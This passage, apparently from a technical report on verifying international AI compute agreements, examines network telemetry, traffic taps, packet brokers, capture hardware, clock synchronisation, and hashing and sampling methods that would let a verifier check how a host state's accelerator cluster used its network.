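When the verifier compares two readings from the same link, they can also disagree because of small differences in what the counters include, even if neither has been falsified. In NVIDIA's sampler, the count of received bytes includes loopback traffic, which a card sends to itself, but the count of sent bytes doesn't. The received count also leaves out packets that arrived damaged.

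### How a packet collects telemetry

In-band telemetry can report a packet's route through the network, which counters do not. For example, a RoCE packet sent from one server to another might pass through a leaf switch, a spine switch and a second leaf switch. The P4.org Applications Working Group's *In-band Network Telemetry (INT) Dataplane Specification* (2020) describes the best-known telemetry format.

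1. The first leaf switch checks the packet's addresses against a list of traffic to monitor. If the packet matches, the switch inserts a header with a row of bits, each of which requests one kind of measurement. It then adds its own measurements.
2. The spine switch reads the same bits and adds its measurements in front of the earlier ones. These can include its identity, the length of the queue the packet joined, the arrival time and the time the packet spent in the switch.
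3. The second leaf switch adds its own measurements, removes the whole record and sends it to a collector. The receiving server gets the original packet.

Network cards can take over the first and last jobs. The sender can also limit how many hops may add data, so that a packet caught in a loop doesn't keep growing.

This mode, INT-MD, changes the packet most. In INT-MX, the packet carries only the instructions, and each switch sends its measurements directly to the collector. In INT-XD, the switches follow stored instructions and do not modify the packet.

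INT-XD fits best with taps that hash traffic. INT-MD can put its record right after a RoCE packet's UDP header, where a tap might treat it as part of the payload. A hash computed between the leaf and the spine would then not match the original data unless the tap removed the record first. The working group also warns that marking INT packets with a special port number is likely to send them along a different path. The record would then describe a route the packet might not otherwise have taken.

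### INT and IOAM

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, has a similar format called IOAM. *Data Fields for In Situ Operations, Administration, and Maintenance (IOAM)* (Brockners, Bhandari and Mizrahi, 2022) defines its contents, and other standards specify how each protocol carries them. The first device can reserve space in the packet for all the later ones to fill, which suits software, or each device can add its own space, which suits some switch hardware.

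The table gives the calculated size of a record with four measurements from three switches.

| | INT-MD | IOAM |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed headers | 16 bytes | 8 bytes, plus the carrying protocol's own |
| Switch identity | 4 bytes | 4 bytes |
| Queue length | 4 bytes | 4 bytes |
| Arrival time | 8 bytes | 8 bytes |
| Time spent in the switch | 4 bytes | 4 bytes |
| Total per switch | 20 bytes | 20 bytes |
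| Total for three switches | 76 bytes | 68 bytes |
| Share of a 4,096-byte packet | 1.9% | 1.7% |

The last link carries all 76 extra bytes if the receiving card strips the INT record, but no link carries more than 56 extra bytes if the last switch strips it.

Collecting the records is harder than carrying them. A 400 Gb/s port can send about 12 million 4,096-byte packets a second. At 60 bytes of measurements per packet, the 256 accelerators would generate about 1.5 Tb/s of telemetry. Sampling one packet in a thousand would reduce this to about 1.5 Gb/s, or 16 TB a day. Switches can also report only certain events, and *Telemetry Report Format* (2020) lists queue congestion and dropped packets among the possible triggers.

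*Path Tracing* (2023), a newer and more compact IETF proposal, fits a trace of 14 hops into 40 bytes. The draft expired in April 2024. OpenAI's version of MRC already puts the full route in each packet, so telemetry would mainly add queue lengths and times.

INT and IOAM also share some weaknesses as evidence. Neither standard defines exactly what a queue reading means. That depends on how the switch's memory works, so the verifier needs the manufacturer's definition. A switch that doesn't support the format can forward the packet without leaving a record. Both formats offer ways to detect the missing record. IOAM, for example, can record the packet's hop limit, which drops by one at each router, so a missing router leaves a gap in the recorded values.

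Both formats are designed for networks in which one organisation runs every device. The INT specification describes the switches that add and remove telemetry data as "trusted", and under both standards the operator is responsible for keeping telemetry inside its network. An agreement would need an exception that lets telemetry reach the verifier.

### Programmable switches

In-band network telemetry (INT) came out of work on P4, a language for describing how a switch processes packets. Owners can load new programs onto a programmable switch chip, unlike a conventional chip, whose functions are built in.

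The program runs as a series of match-action stages. A parser first picks out the packet's header fields. Each stage then compares some of these fields with a table and performs a small action, such as changing a field or adding to a counter. For example, one stage might check for the port number that identifies RoCE, and a later one might add the packet's length to its sender's total.

This is fast because each packet spends a short, fixed time in each stage, but that also limits what the program can do. The first version of Tofino, the best-known programmable switch chip, had 12 stages per pipeline, and the whole chip had only tens of megabytes of memory for tables and counters. At the 200 bytes per connection that Cankaya and colleagues estimate for their warden, 20 MB would hold about 100,000 connections. The stages also work on headers and can't process a whole 4,096-byte payload, so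 an FPGA is better suited to hashing payloads.

Within these limits, researchers have run many kinds of monitoring program, including sketches that estimate the size of traffic flows. *In-Band Network Telemetry Implementation in P4*, an open-source project, has tested all three INT modes on Tofino switches. *In-Band Network Telemetry Tests in NREN Networks* (2022), from GÉANT, the European association of research networks, reports trials and describes the results as a first step towards monitoring high-capacity networks. SD-Fabric, an open-source networking system, uses INT-XD to send reports from both switches and servers.

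### NetWarden

NetWarden, an active warden that Xing, Kang and Chen presented in 2020, is the monitoring program most relevant to verification. Its fast path, in the Tofino chip, rewrites header fields that could carry hidden data and records the time gaps between packets. Its slow path, in software, runs statistical tests on those gaps because the tests are too complicated for the chip's match-action stages. When a connection looks suspicious, NetWarden changes the timing of its packets to disrupt any message hidden in the gaps.

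Delaying packets slows TCP connections, so NetWarden temporarily speeds up the affected connections, for example by acknowledging some data early. In tests on a switch with 100 Gb/s ports, these measures kept the overall loss of performance small.

NetWarden solves an easier problem than the Secure Gateway Device. NetWarden's owner trusts the switch, and the system re-times only suspicious connections instead of all traffic. It was built for TCP, so it offers little evidence about RDMA between accelerators.

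### After Tofino

Much of this research relied on the Tofino switch chip, which has no successor. According to CodiLime's *In-band network telemetry (INT)*, Barefoot, the chip's original maker, promoted INT as one of its core functions. Intel bought Barefoot in 2019 but announced in January 2023 that it would stop developing new switch chips. In January 2025 it released Tofino's P4 software as open source. Existing switches still work, but the fastest model in general use, Tofino 2, handles 12.8 Tb/s, an eighth of the capacity of Broadcom's newest chips.

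Other companies still sell programmable switches. Cisco describes its Silicon One chips as programmable in P4, and Broadcom's Trident line uses its own programming language. A verifier could ask for custom monitoring, but would have to adapt programs written for Tofino and retest them.

The other option is a smart network card, which has programmable processors that can run monitoring software separately from the server. NVIDIA's 400 Gb/s BlueField-3 can run the counter sampler on its Arm cores. NVIDIA announced an 800 Gb/s successor, BlueField-4, in October 2025. AMD's 400 Gb/s Pollara card is programmable in P4.

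In NVIDIA's racks, BlueField cards already connect the servers to the storage and management networks, so adding monitoring there might take only new software. The scale-out network uses ConnectX cards, whose sampler depends on software running on the server.

A smart network card could also sit behind a splitter and process the copied traffic. nacicankaya reports that participants in the verification workshop considered this for demonstrations. They found smart network cards easier to experiment with, but FPGAs better for security.

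### Telemetry in RDMA networks

The classic use of INT in an RDMA network is HPCC, a congestion control method that Li and colleagues at Alibaba and several universities published in 2019. HPCC gives the sender measurements it can use to work out how much to slow down, whereas ECN signals only that a queue is too long.

Each switch adds 8 bytes to the packet: a timestamp, the bytes its port has sent, the length of its queue and the speed of the link. With 2 more bytes for the header, a path through five switches takes 42 bytes, or 1% of a 4,096-byte packet. The receiver copies the record into its acknowledgement. From two successive records, the sender calculates each link's load:

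U = q/(B × T) + r/B

Here q is the queue length, B the link capacity, T the round-trip time without congestion, and r the port's sending rate. On a 400 Gb/s link with a round-trip time of 10 microseconds, a port sending at 90% of capacity with 50 kB in its queue has a load of 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0. HPCC aims for 0.95, so the sender cuts the data it has in transit by about 5%. Li and colleagues found that HPCC shortened transfers by up to 95% compared with two earlier methods.

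This is good evidence that switches can measure RDMA traffic packet by packet without adding much to it. But HPCC needs only the readings that help set the sending rate and can discard them a moment later, while a verifier would have to collect and keep them.

Comparable figures from the large AI clusters of 2025 and 2026 are scarce. Spectrum-X's adaptive routing uses the same kind of queue measurement at very large scale, but its switches act on the readings directly and don't have to write them into packets. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's small experiment is the 2026 test closest to a verifier's needs.

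### Questions about compute

With honest readings, a verifier could answer several practical questions about how a cluster used its network.

| Question | Counters | In-band telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| How much data did each accelerator send over the scale-out network? | Yes | An estimate, if the switches sample packets |
| When were the links busy? | Yes, to within the sampling interval | Yes, for monitored traffic |
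| Which servers exchanged data, and by which route? | No | Yes, for monitored traffic |
| Did traffic between pods stay under an agreed cap? | Yes, with counters at the pod's boundary | An estimate |
| Did somebody unplug a link? | Yes | No |
| How much data did GPUs exchange over NVLink? | No, not from network cards | No |
| Which model or data did the accelerators use? | No | No |

Counters could also be used to check the taps. A 400 Gb/s port can send 44 billion packets in an hour, and the card counts each one. If the monitor behind a splitter missed one packet in 100,000, its total would be about 440,000 short. It is best to compare the two totals when the link is idle, because neither is changing. The comparison would show how many packets the monitor had missed but not which ones.

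The same arithmetic can reveal mistakes in the host state's equipment list. If a leaf switch received much more data from below than the declared cards sent, it is probably connected to a server or cable that the list leaves out.

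## Can packet brokers and capture cards keep up?

Vendors say the fastest commercial recorders can store everything that crosses a full 400 Gb/s link. Recording all 256 scale-out links in the running example would take about 256 of these recorders, and their disks would fill within an hour. nacicankaya's design reads only one link at a time, so a single capture card and modest storage might be enough.

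Brokers and recorders must first convert the copied light back into packets. They normally use ordinary plug-in transceivers for this, but a 90/10 tap supplies less light than the minimum at which the standard requires a 400G-DR4 receiver to work. Corning's measurements suggest that some modules would still work. A verifier who wanted a more sensitive module might not be able to use it, because Gigamon's TA series brokers support only Gigamon transceivers, according to the company's *GigaVUE TA Series Features and Benefits*.

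The host state would also want to be sure that no light could travel back from the monitoring equipment into its network. NEOX Networks sells taps with built-in optical isolation for this purpose, but only with duplex connectors, not the multi-fibre connectors that DR4 uses.

### What a broker does to the copies

A packet broker is a switch-like device, as Cubro (2022) explains, that processes the copies in several steps. Products differ, but a typical order is:

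1. **Receive.** The broker takes in packets on ports connected to taps or mirrors.
2. **Aggregate.** It merges the packets from several ports into one stream. Two half-empty links fit on one output of the same speed, but two full ones don't.
3. **Filter.** It compares the header fields with a list of rules and keeps only the packets that match, such as RoCE packets.
4. **Remove duplicates.** A packet may pass one tap below a leaf switch and another above it. The broker compares each packet with recent ones and discards repeats.
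5. **Trim.** It cuts off the end of each packet or removes headers that the recorder doesn't need.
6. **Stamp.** It attaches the time at which the packet arrived. The broker should read the clock in step 1, before the packet waits in a queue.
7. **Balance.** It divides the packets among the recorders. Brokers often hash the addresses, port numbers and protocol, so that every packet of a connection goes to the same recorder.

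Balancing works well when there are many small connections, but a gradient exchange may have a few large ones. The hash could send several of them to one recorder and leave others idle. Packet spraying can instead scatter one transfer across many recorders. With OpenAI's version of MRC, this would happen if the hash included the destination address, because that address contains the packet's route.

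Removing duplicates can also destroy evidence. If a server resends a lost packet, the broker may mistake the resent packet for a duplicate of the original and discard it. The verifier might prefer to keep all copies and identify the duplicates later.

### Sixteen brokers for one unit

Gigamon's TA400E broker has 32 ports of 400 Gb/s, or 12.8 Tb/s in total. Extreme Networks' *Extreme 9920 Cloud-Native Network Visibility Platform* gives the same total for a chassis with eight slots that can each hold four 400 Gb/s ports. Larger brokers may be available. Arista's *Supported Software, Controller Hardware, and Switch Hardware* describes broker software that runs on Arista's ordinary switches. Arista added support for modular switches with several line cards in a release it described in 2024.

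A tap copies each direction of a link separately, so the unit's 256 links produce 512 feeds. At full load these carry 204.8 Tb/s, which equals the capacity of sixteen 12.8 Tb/s brokers, but those brokers would have no ports left for the recorders. If each input and output needed its own port and the brokers forwarded all the traffic, the unit would need 32 brokers.

Trimming packets reduces the number of outputs needed. If the brokers kept only the first 128 bytes of every 4,096-byte packet, each could use 30 ports for taps and two for recorders, so 18 brokers would be enough. More complicated processing takes more equipment. Gigamon does it on a separate series of devices, and its comparison chart lists a maximum of 6.4 Tb/s for the largest, the HC3.

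nacicankaya's optical switch avoids most of this, because the equipment behind it has to keep up with only 400 Gb/s.

### Packets every few nanoseconds

A capture card writes every packet that reaches its port to a server's memory. Many use an FPGA because processing packets in hardware is faster and more predictable than in software.

The smallest Ethernet frame is 64 bytes, but it takes up 84 bytes on the link with its preamble and the gap between frames. At 400 Gb/s, one can arrive every 1.7 nanoseconds, or 595 million a second. If 4,096-byte packets fill the link instead, one arrives about every 82 nanoseconds, or 12 million a second. The card therefore has 49 times as many packets to process when the link is full of the smallest frames.

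The maker's test results for the fastest recorder described here show this difference. GL's *Duplex 400G Wirespeed Packet Capture and Extraction Solution for High-Speed Networks* claims sustained recording to disk at 800 Gb/s with two NVIDIA BlueField-3 cards. But each card handled only 246 million 64-byte frames a second, 41% of the maximum for a 400 Gb/s link.

Gradients travel mostly in large packets, so this packet limit may not matter when the recorder stores whole packets. It matters more after trimming, which shrinks the packets but leaves their number unchanged, at about 6.2 billion a second for the unit. If each card could handle 246 million of the 128-byte copies a second, the verifier would need 26 cards, or 13 of GL's recorders. By volume alone, the trimmed traffic would need about ten recorders, so the packet limit raises the number by about a third. Storing whole packets would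 take far more, at 256 recorders.

### How makers tested their claims

GL ran its tests for hours at a time with artificial traffic. Two computers generated eight 100 Gb/s streams, and a switch forwarded them to the recorder over four 400 Gb/s ports. If the switch divided the traffic evenly, each port carried only half its capacity.

The recorder also uses a hash to sort packets into 16 queues, and a separate processor thread empties each one. If one RDMA connection filled a link, all its packets would land in the same queue, so a single thread would have to handle them. A test with a real gradient exchange would show whether it could keep up.

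DYNANIC's *Complete FPGA-based SmartNIC solution on XpressSX AGI-FH400G hardware* claims that the card delivers the full 400 Gb/s to a server's memory, again based on the maker's own measurements. *A 400Gbit Ethernet core enabling High Data Rate Streaming from FPGAs* (2024) reports a test by radio astronomy researchers, who need to move telescope data into computers. They sent numbered packets from an FPGA to a server with a 400 Gb/s card and adjusted the rate until none went missing. After start-up, the server received up to 362 Gb/s without loss. The data went to memory and GPUs, and the test did not include disks.

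A capture card's PCIe slot can be a bottleneck. A 16-lane PCIe 4.0 slot carries about 250 Gb/s each way before overhead, and a PCIe 5.0 slot about 500 Gb/s. Napatech's *NT400D13 PCIe4 SmartNIC with Link-Capture Software* therefore lists a sustained rate of 220 Gb/s for a card with two 200 Gb/s ports. The card can capture both ports without loss only in bursts, although nacicankaya describes Napatech's cards as lossless on both ports. iWave's *Speedster7t SmartNIC* has an 800 Gb/s port but only one PCIe 5.0 connection, so the card would have to filter, trim or hash a full link's traffic before passing it to the server.

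Third-party tests of packet recorders are easier to find at lower speeds. Tolly's *cPacket cStor 200S Packet Capture & Analytics Observability* reports no loss on one or two 100 Gb/s links, in a test that cPacket sponsored. FMADIO's *100% Packet Capture* advertises 400 Gb/s equipment but lists a sustained disk rate of 200 Gb/s.

### Buffers and disks

A recorder can capture a burst that arrives faster than its disks can write if it has enough memory to hold the excess. Cubro (2020) lists 24 MB of buffer memory for an older broker. If two 100 Gb/s inputs running at full rate fed one 100 Gb/s output, that memory would fill in about 2 milliseconds.

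Napatech's card has a 16 GB buffer and can absorb a 400 Gb/s burst for 450 milliseconds. In the earlier Llama example, exchanging gradients over 128 links took 130 milliseconds, so the buffer could hold a burst of that length. The card would then need a quieter period to empty it.

This kind of memory is well suited to sampling. At 50 gigabytes a second, 16 GB fills in 0.32 seconds. If the recorder filled the memory once every 6.4 seconds, it would be recording 5% of the time, the share in nacicankaya's design. The disk would then need to write only 2.5 gigabytes a second, which one fast solid-state drive can manage. These figures are calculated, not tested, and the card would also need a 400 Gb/s port, which Napatech's lacks.

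Continuous recording needs many drives. GL's recorder gathers packets into 4 MB segments and spreads them over up to 20 drives, each of which must write about 5 gigabytes a second. If a drive falls behind, the recorder can lose a whole segment, which holds about 1,000 packets of 4,096 bytes. The recorder counts these losses, and a verifier would need to keep the counts with the recording.

The drives also fill quickly. nacicankaya mentions a 100 Gb/s tap from LDA with 60 TB of storage. At 400 Gb/s, that much storage would fill in 20 minutes.

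| Storage | One direction at 400 Gb/s | Both directions, 800 Gb/s | nacicankaya's sample, 20 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 TB (LDA) | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 6.7 hours |
| 220 TB (cPacket) | 73 minutes | 37 minutes | 24 hours |
| 240 TB (GL) | 80 minutes | 40 minutes | 27 hours |

These times are calculated for full load. GL's recorder overwrites its oldest data when the drives are full, so a verifier would have to copy anything worth keeping before then.

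Even a fast receiver occasionally misses a packet. *A 40 Gbit/s FPGA-based RoCEv2 transport for detector readout* (2026) reports three hour-long transfers of 16.4 TB each, with four or five packets lost in each transfer, or about three in ten billion. The receiver requested the missing packets again, which a recorder behind a passive tap can't do. At the same loss rate, the recorder would miss one 4,096-byte packet about every four and a half minutes on a full 400 Gb/s feed.

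### InfiniBand recorders

The products above are for Ethernet. Napatech lists only Ethernet standards, and GL describes Ethernet capture, so neither is a ready-made option for a 400 Gb/s InfiniBand cluster. A specialised InfiniBand analyser may exist, but its maker would need to show a verifier that it works at this speed.

The BlueField-3 card in GL's recorder can also work as a 400 Gb/s InfiniBand port, but it may not be able to record InfiniBand traffic from a tap. An InfiniBand port normally sets up its link by exchanging signals with the port at the other end, and a port behind a splitter can only receive. An FPGA could be programmed to receive without replying, but it would also need a decoder for InfiniBand packets.

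### Where the timestamp comes from

If a packet waits in a broker or switch before a recorder timestamps it, the timestamp includes that delay. FMADIO's recorders can instead use timestamps that a broker added at its input port.

The fibre from the splitter to the monitoring equipment also delays the signal by about 5 nanoseconds per metre. If one tap had 100 metres more fibre than another, its timestamps would be about 500 nanoseconds later than the other's unless the verifier corrected for the difference.

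The equipment needs a common clock, often a satellite receiver. One way to distribute the time is a pulse per second (PPS), an electrical signal that marks the start of each second. Another is the Precision Time Protocol (PTP), which exchanges messages over a network. The main clock sends a message at time t₁, and the device receives it at t₂ on its own clock. The device replies at t₃, and the main clock receives the reply at t₄. The device's clock is then ahead by:

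offset = [(t₂ − t₁) − (t₄ − t₃)] / 2

This assumes that messages take equally long in both directions. If one direction has 20 metres more fibre, its messages take 100 nanoseconds longer, and the device's clock is wrong by 50 nanoseconds.

White Rabbit is a more accurate version of PTP in which all devices also share a frequency source (Arista, 2021), so their clocks tick at the same rate between corrections. Deutsche Börse (2019), the German stock exchange operator, gives synchronisation errors of about 50 nanoseconds for PTP and 0.5 nanoseconds for White Rabbit.

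Two packets from different taps can appear in the wrong order if the clocks disagree by more than the time between the packets. The table assumes each clock can be wrong by the stated amount in either direction.

| Error of each clock | Largest disagreement | 4,096-byte packets per 400 Gb/s link in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nanoseconds | 1 nanosecond | 0.01 |
| 10 nanoseconds | 20 nanoseconds | 0.24 |
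| 50 nanoseconds | 100 nanoseconds | 1.2 |
| 1 microsecond | 2 microseconds | 24 |

GL and FMADIO both claim accuracy of 10 nanoseconds. That is enough to match a tensor to a training step that lasts seconds, or to follow a packet through a switch that takes 500 nanoseconds to forward it. It may not be enough to tell which of two packets on separate links came first.

The file format can lose this accuracy. Napatech's card can save timestamps in nanoseconds or microseconds. A full link can carry 12 packets of 4,096 bytes in one microsecond, so all 12 can get the same timestamp if the card saves microseconds.

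### Stock exchanges

Stock exchanges already use this kind of equipment because a few nanoseconds can decide whose order comes first. Deutsche Börse installed 60 tapping and timestamping devices in its Frankfurt data centre, which went live in summer 2017, according to A-Team Insight. The devices came from Metamako and are now part of Arista's 7130 series.

Arista describes devices that combine taps, aggregation, timestamps and buffers. Each has 32 GB of buffer memory and a precise internal clock synchronised to an external pulse-per-second (PPS) signal. The exchange uses the records to establish the sequence in which orders arrive, investigate faults and check that its switches treat customers equally. It also measures the lengths of the cables to customers' racks.

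nacicankaya cites this deployment as a precedent for lossless capture, and points to European and American trading rules, MiFID II and Reg NMS, under which firms rely on timestamped records as evidence. The precedent is good for timing and continuous operation. It is weaker for speed and scale, because Deutsche Börse's devices monitor 10 Gb/s lines. A 32 GB buffer could hold about 26 seconds of traffic from one such line, but only 0.64 seconds at 400 Gb/s. One unit of 256 accelerators would also have 512 feeds to record.

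The trust problem is different too. Deutsche Börse chose the devices, runs them in its own network and can read the traffic. Traders who object can complain to a regulator or trade elsewhere. In Cankaya's system, a verifier has to rely on equipment inside a rival state's data centre, neither side trusts the other's chips, and only hashes leave the site.

Deutsche Börse's *State-of-the-art network time synchronisation with the T7 trading infrastructure* describes how the exchange sells customers access to its White Rabbit time signal and a daily file of precise timestamps, so traders can compare the exchange's times with their own. A host state and a verifier could likewise each keep a clock and compare their records of when the same hashes arrived.

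## Can captured traffic be reduced on site and still serve as evidence?

A recorder on a full 400 Gb/s link fills its disks in about an hour, so a tap that runs for months must reduce its data on site. Hashes can later prove exactly what crossed a link, but only if the host state keeps the original data or can reproduce every bit. Random samples preserve a little of the traffic and support a statistical conclusion about the rest. Sketches, which are small tables of running estimates, preserve volumes and connection counts but no content.

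### Hashing storage traffic in blocks

nacicankaya's storage taps would be able to process 3 Tb/s per unit, about twice the average traffic that the design assumes. If a tap divides 3 Tb/s into blocks of 1 MB, it has to hash 375,000 blocks a second. Each hash is 32 bytes long, so the tap produces 12 MB of hashes a second, or about 1 TB a day. The traffic itself would come to 32 PB a day, about 31,000 times as much.

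For the hashing, nacicankaya cites an FPGA circuit that runs the SHA-3 algorithm at about 34 Gb/s and uses about 5,500 lookup tables, the small programmable elements that make up most of the chip. At 3 Tb/s, the taps would need 89 such circuits with about 490,000 lookup tables in total, nearly all of the 522,720 on one mid-range Kintex KU15P chip. Spread over three to six of these chips, hashing would use 16 to 31% of each and leave room for the circuits that read packet headers. These figures are calculated from published components, not measured on a complete tap.

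The choice of block size trades the volume of hashes against the amount of data needed to answer a challenge. With 4,096-byte blocks, the hashes would total 253 TB a day. With 1 GB blocks, they would total only 1 GB a day, but the host state would have to produce a full gigabyte to answer a single challenge. Cankaya and colleagues calculate an extreme case at the building's edge, where a hash for every Ethernet frame from 100,000 accelerators would fill 200 PB a year, almost a sixth as much as the original data. They list the right block size as an open question.

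A Merkle tree can further reduce how much the verifier has to store. The tap hashes the block hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash is left. If the tap sent one such final hash a second, the verifier would store less than 3 MB a day. The host state would keep the rest of the tree, and could prove that a block belonged to the tree by supplying 19 intermediate hashes, or 608 bytes. Cankaya suggests that taps sign such hashes so that the host state can't quietly drop a commitment on its way to the verifier.

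### What happens in a challenge

When the verifier challenges a hash, the host state enters the original data and a description of the computation into a secure environment inside the data centre. In Cankaya's design, each side's computer hashes the data, reassembles the file or answer, reruns the computation and checks whether the agreement allowed it. If the computers reach the same result, they release it.

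The host state fails the challenge if the original is missing or gives the wrong hash. If the hash matches but the rerun gives a different result, the two sides investigate, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. They also investigate if their computers disagree, and in that case no result leaves the environment.

The tap doesn't identify what a block contains, so the host state keeps a list of which hashes belong to which file or answer. Cankaya and colleagues give an example with blocks of 150 frames and one token per frame. If the cluster sends a 120-token answer followed by a 70-token answer, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The host state has to supply both answers to reproduce that hash. The verifier doesn't have to trust the list, because the secure environment can check it against the data.

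### How an honest record can fail

Operators rarely store packet headers, which contain random numbers and other short-lived values. If the tap hashes the headers and the stored host state is missing even one of those values, no one can reproduce the hash from that state. Either the tap can hash the payloads alone, or the host state can include the headers too, which nacicankaya says would roughly triple the storage required.

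Operating systems don't always divide the same data into packets the same way. If a block is a fixed number of packets, its boundaries can move when the host state regenerates the data later, even if the data is identical. Cankaya reports that a custom networking system can produce the same packets every time, but the research is unpublished.

A missing packet can do more damage. At the loss rate in the detector experiment described earlier, taps on 3 Tb/s of traffic would miss a 4,096-byte packet about every 36 seconds. If each block started where the previous one ended, one missing packet would shift all later boundaries, and every later hash would fail. If blocks instead started at fixed sequence numbers or file positions, each missing packet would spoil only one block, and about 1 in 14 million blocks would be spoiled over a day.

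**Irreproducible tensors.** The host state has to regenerate most scale-out tensors, so their hashes match only if the rerun is exact. Besides the conditions described earlier, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), the paper behind Cankaya's replay method, requires the software to avoid floating-point atomics, operations in which many threads add to the same number in whatever order they finish.

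*EigenAI* (2026) describes a stricter system, which also fixes the driver version and turns off automatic tuning, so a checker only has to compare two strings of bytes. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) replaces floating-point numbers with integers, which give the same sum in any order. With this method, a small language model gave the same output hash on an Apple laptop chip and an AMD server processor. All three works deal with inference, so for gradients from a large training run, keeping the sampled tensors is still safer.

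The host state could use the optical copy of the tap's output, described in Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, to check each hash without waiting for a challenge. It could then report a mismatch the same day, while both sides still had the evidence to find the cause.

### How long to keep the originals

Hashing shrinks the verifier's records, but the host state still has to store the full-size originals. This is manageable for files, because a dataset the cluster reads a hundred times needs only one copy. Checkpoints take more space. At 16 bytes per weight, a checkpoint of Llama 3.1 405B is about 6.5 TB. Saving one every hour for three months would produce 14 PB, which would fit on 500 drives costing about €250,000 at the prices Cankaya and colleagues assume.

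nacicankaya expects that operators could store inference traffic, training data and some checkpoints indefinitely, although the law may not always allow it. They could delete other data once the verifier had chosen and checked its samples. But early deletion has a cost for the verifier. Cankaya points out that inspectors can re-examine stored records with better software years later, so a cheater has to fool future methods as well as current ones.

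### What a hash can give away

Nobody can run a hash function backwards, but a verifier can guess the data, hash the guess and look for a match. If each hash covered one token in an otherwise predictable message, the verifier would need to try only about 200,000 possible tokens.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate how long a text must be to resist this attack. They assume a chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second, the speed of Bitcoin-mining hardware, and runs for a month. It could try every three-token sequence from the full vocabulary and about a third of the four-token sequences. If only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position, it could recover almost seven tokens. They recommend at least ten tokens per message, or blocks of many frames.

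Storage blocks are too big for the verifier to guess their contents from their hashes, but it may already have a copy of a file the cluster loads. It could hash a public dataset or an open model and recognise when the cluster loaded either one. Identical blocks also have identical hashes, so the verifier could see when the cluster loaded the same secret file again, without learning its contents. A Merkle tree would hide these patterns because the verifier wouldn't receive the individual hashes.

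### The mathematics of random challenges

The verifier can't rerun everything, so it challenges records at random. Suppose a fraction p of the records are false. One randomly chosen record is true with probability 1 − p, and k independently chosen records are all true with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. The probability of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

With p = 0.001 and k = 3,200, the probability that every challenged record is true is 0.999<sup>3,200</sup>, or about 0.04. The verifier therefore has a 96% chance of finding a false record, as Cankaya and colleagues calculate. The formula doesn't depend on the total number of records, so 3,200 challenges work as well for a billion records as for a million.

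| Challenges | 1% of records false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,200 | Over 99.9% | 96% | 27% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

A host state with 0.1% false records would have only a 4% chance of passing, but a clean result doesn't mean there is a 96% chance that the host state is honest. The verifier can also spread the challenges over a month, at about 107 a day, with the same 4% chance of missing the cheating if it continues at the same rate.

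Sampling is much weaker against a single brief violation. If the cluster loads an undeclared 1 TB model once, on a day when its storage network is running at the full 3 Tb/s, the model makes up 1 million of that day's 32 billion blocks. In that case, 3,200 challenges have only a 9% chance of hitting one of the model's blocks, and raising the chance to 95% would take about 97,000 challenges. If the blocks always started at fixed positions in a file, the secure environment could instead compare every hash with a list made from the declared files. This comparison needs no sampling and would immediately reveal a model missing from the list.

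### What the formula assumes

The formula treats every choice as independent, but ten thousand packets from one gradient transfer count as roughly one sample, because they are probably all true or all false together. This matters for nacicankaya's optical switch, which records a single link for a stretch of time.

The host state must also not know which records the verifier will choose while it can still change them. Hashes satisfy this easily because they commit the host state to every block before the verifier picks any. In live sampling, the host state must not find out which link is being recorded, or it could delay a hidden transfer until the recorder moved to another link.

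If the check recognises only half the false records it examines, 3,200 challenges have an 80% chance of finding 0.1% misreporting, instead of 96%. Faults can also make honest records fail. If 1 in 10,000 honest records failed, an audit of 3,200 would have a 27% chance of at least one false alarm. At the rate of 1 in 14 million calculated above for lost packets, only about one audit in 4,000 would have one. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to measure typical faults before deployment and to agree on steps for investigating a failure, with more disclosure at each step, until they can attribute it to error or malice.

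Because there are few challenges, it is practical to use even very slow checks such as zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data behind it. Cankaya uses figures from zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single run of a 13-billion-weight model. At that rate, 30 GPUs could produce 3,200 proofs in a day. He estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as much GPU time per proof, but this extrapolates well beyond the models tested.

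### Count-Min: estimating volumes

A Count-Min sketch estimates how much traffic belongs to each item, such as a pair of machines.

1. The tap starts with a table of zeros. Each row has its own hash function.
2. When a packet arrives, the tap hashes the sender's and receiver's addresses once for each row. Each hash selects one counter in its row, and the tap adds the packet's length to it.
3. To estimate the traffic between two machines, the verifier hashes their addresses in the same way, reads the selected counter in each row and takes the smallest value.

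Different pairs sometimes share a counter, which makes its value too high. The value is never too low, because the tap only adds to it. The row with the smallest value has the least interference.

To keep the error below a fraction ε of all traffic, except with probability δ, the table needs e/ε columns and ln(1/δ) rows, both rounded up (e is about 2.718). With e/ε columns, other pairs add an average of at most ε/e of the total traffic to a counter. The chance that they add more than ε of the total is therefore at most 1/e in each row, and the estimate exceeds the error limit only if this happens in every row.

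For ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, the table has 27,183 columns and 7 rows. That makes 190,281 counters, or about 1.5 MB at 8 bytes each.

The sketch is unnecessary for one unit of 256 accelerators, which has only 65,280 possible pairs of sender and receiver. An exact table of 8-byte counters would take 0.5 MB. The sketch saves memory in the 65,536-accelerator network, where an exact table would take 34 GB. But if each accelerator there sent all its data to one neighbour, each of those pairs would account for only 0.0015% of the traffic, far less than the permitted error of 0.01%.

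Putting a separate sketch on each leaf switch works better. With 32 accelerators below the switch, each of those pairs would account for about 3% of the traffic, and the error would be at most 0.3% of the pair's volume. A programmable switch can update one row of the table in each match-action stage, so seven rows would use seven of the first Tofino's 12 stages. Software elsewhere can find the smallest value. The verifier could also run the sketch on an FPGA behind a splitter to avoid relying on the host state's switch.

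### HyperLogLog: counting machines and connections

HyperLogLog estimates how many different items have passed through a tap, however often each one appears. It relies on long runs of zeros being rare in random bits. About one item in 1,024 has a hash that starts with ten zeros, so finding such a hash suggests that roughly a thousand different items have passed through.

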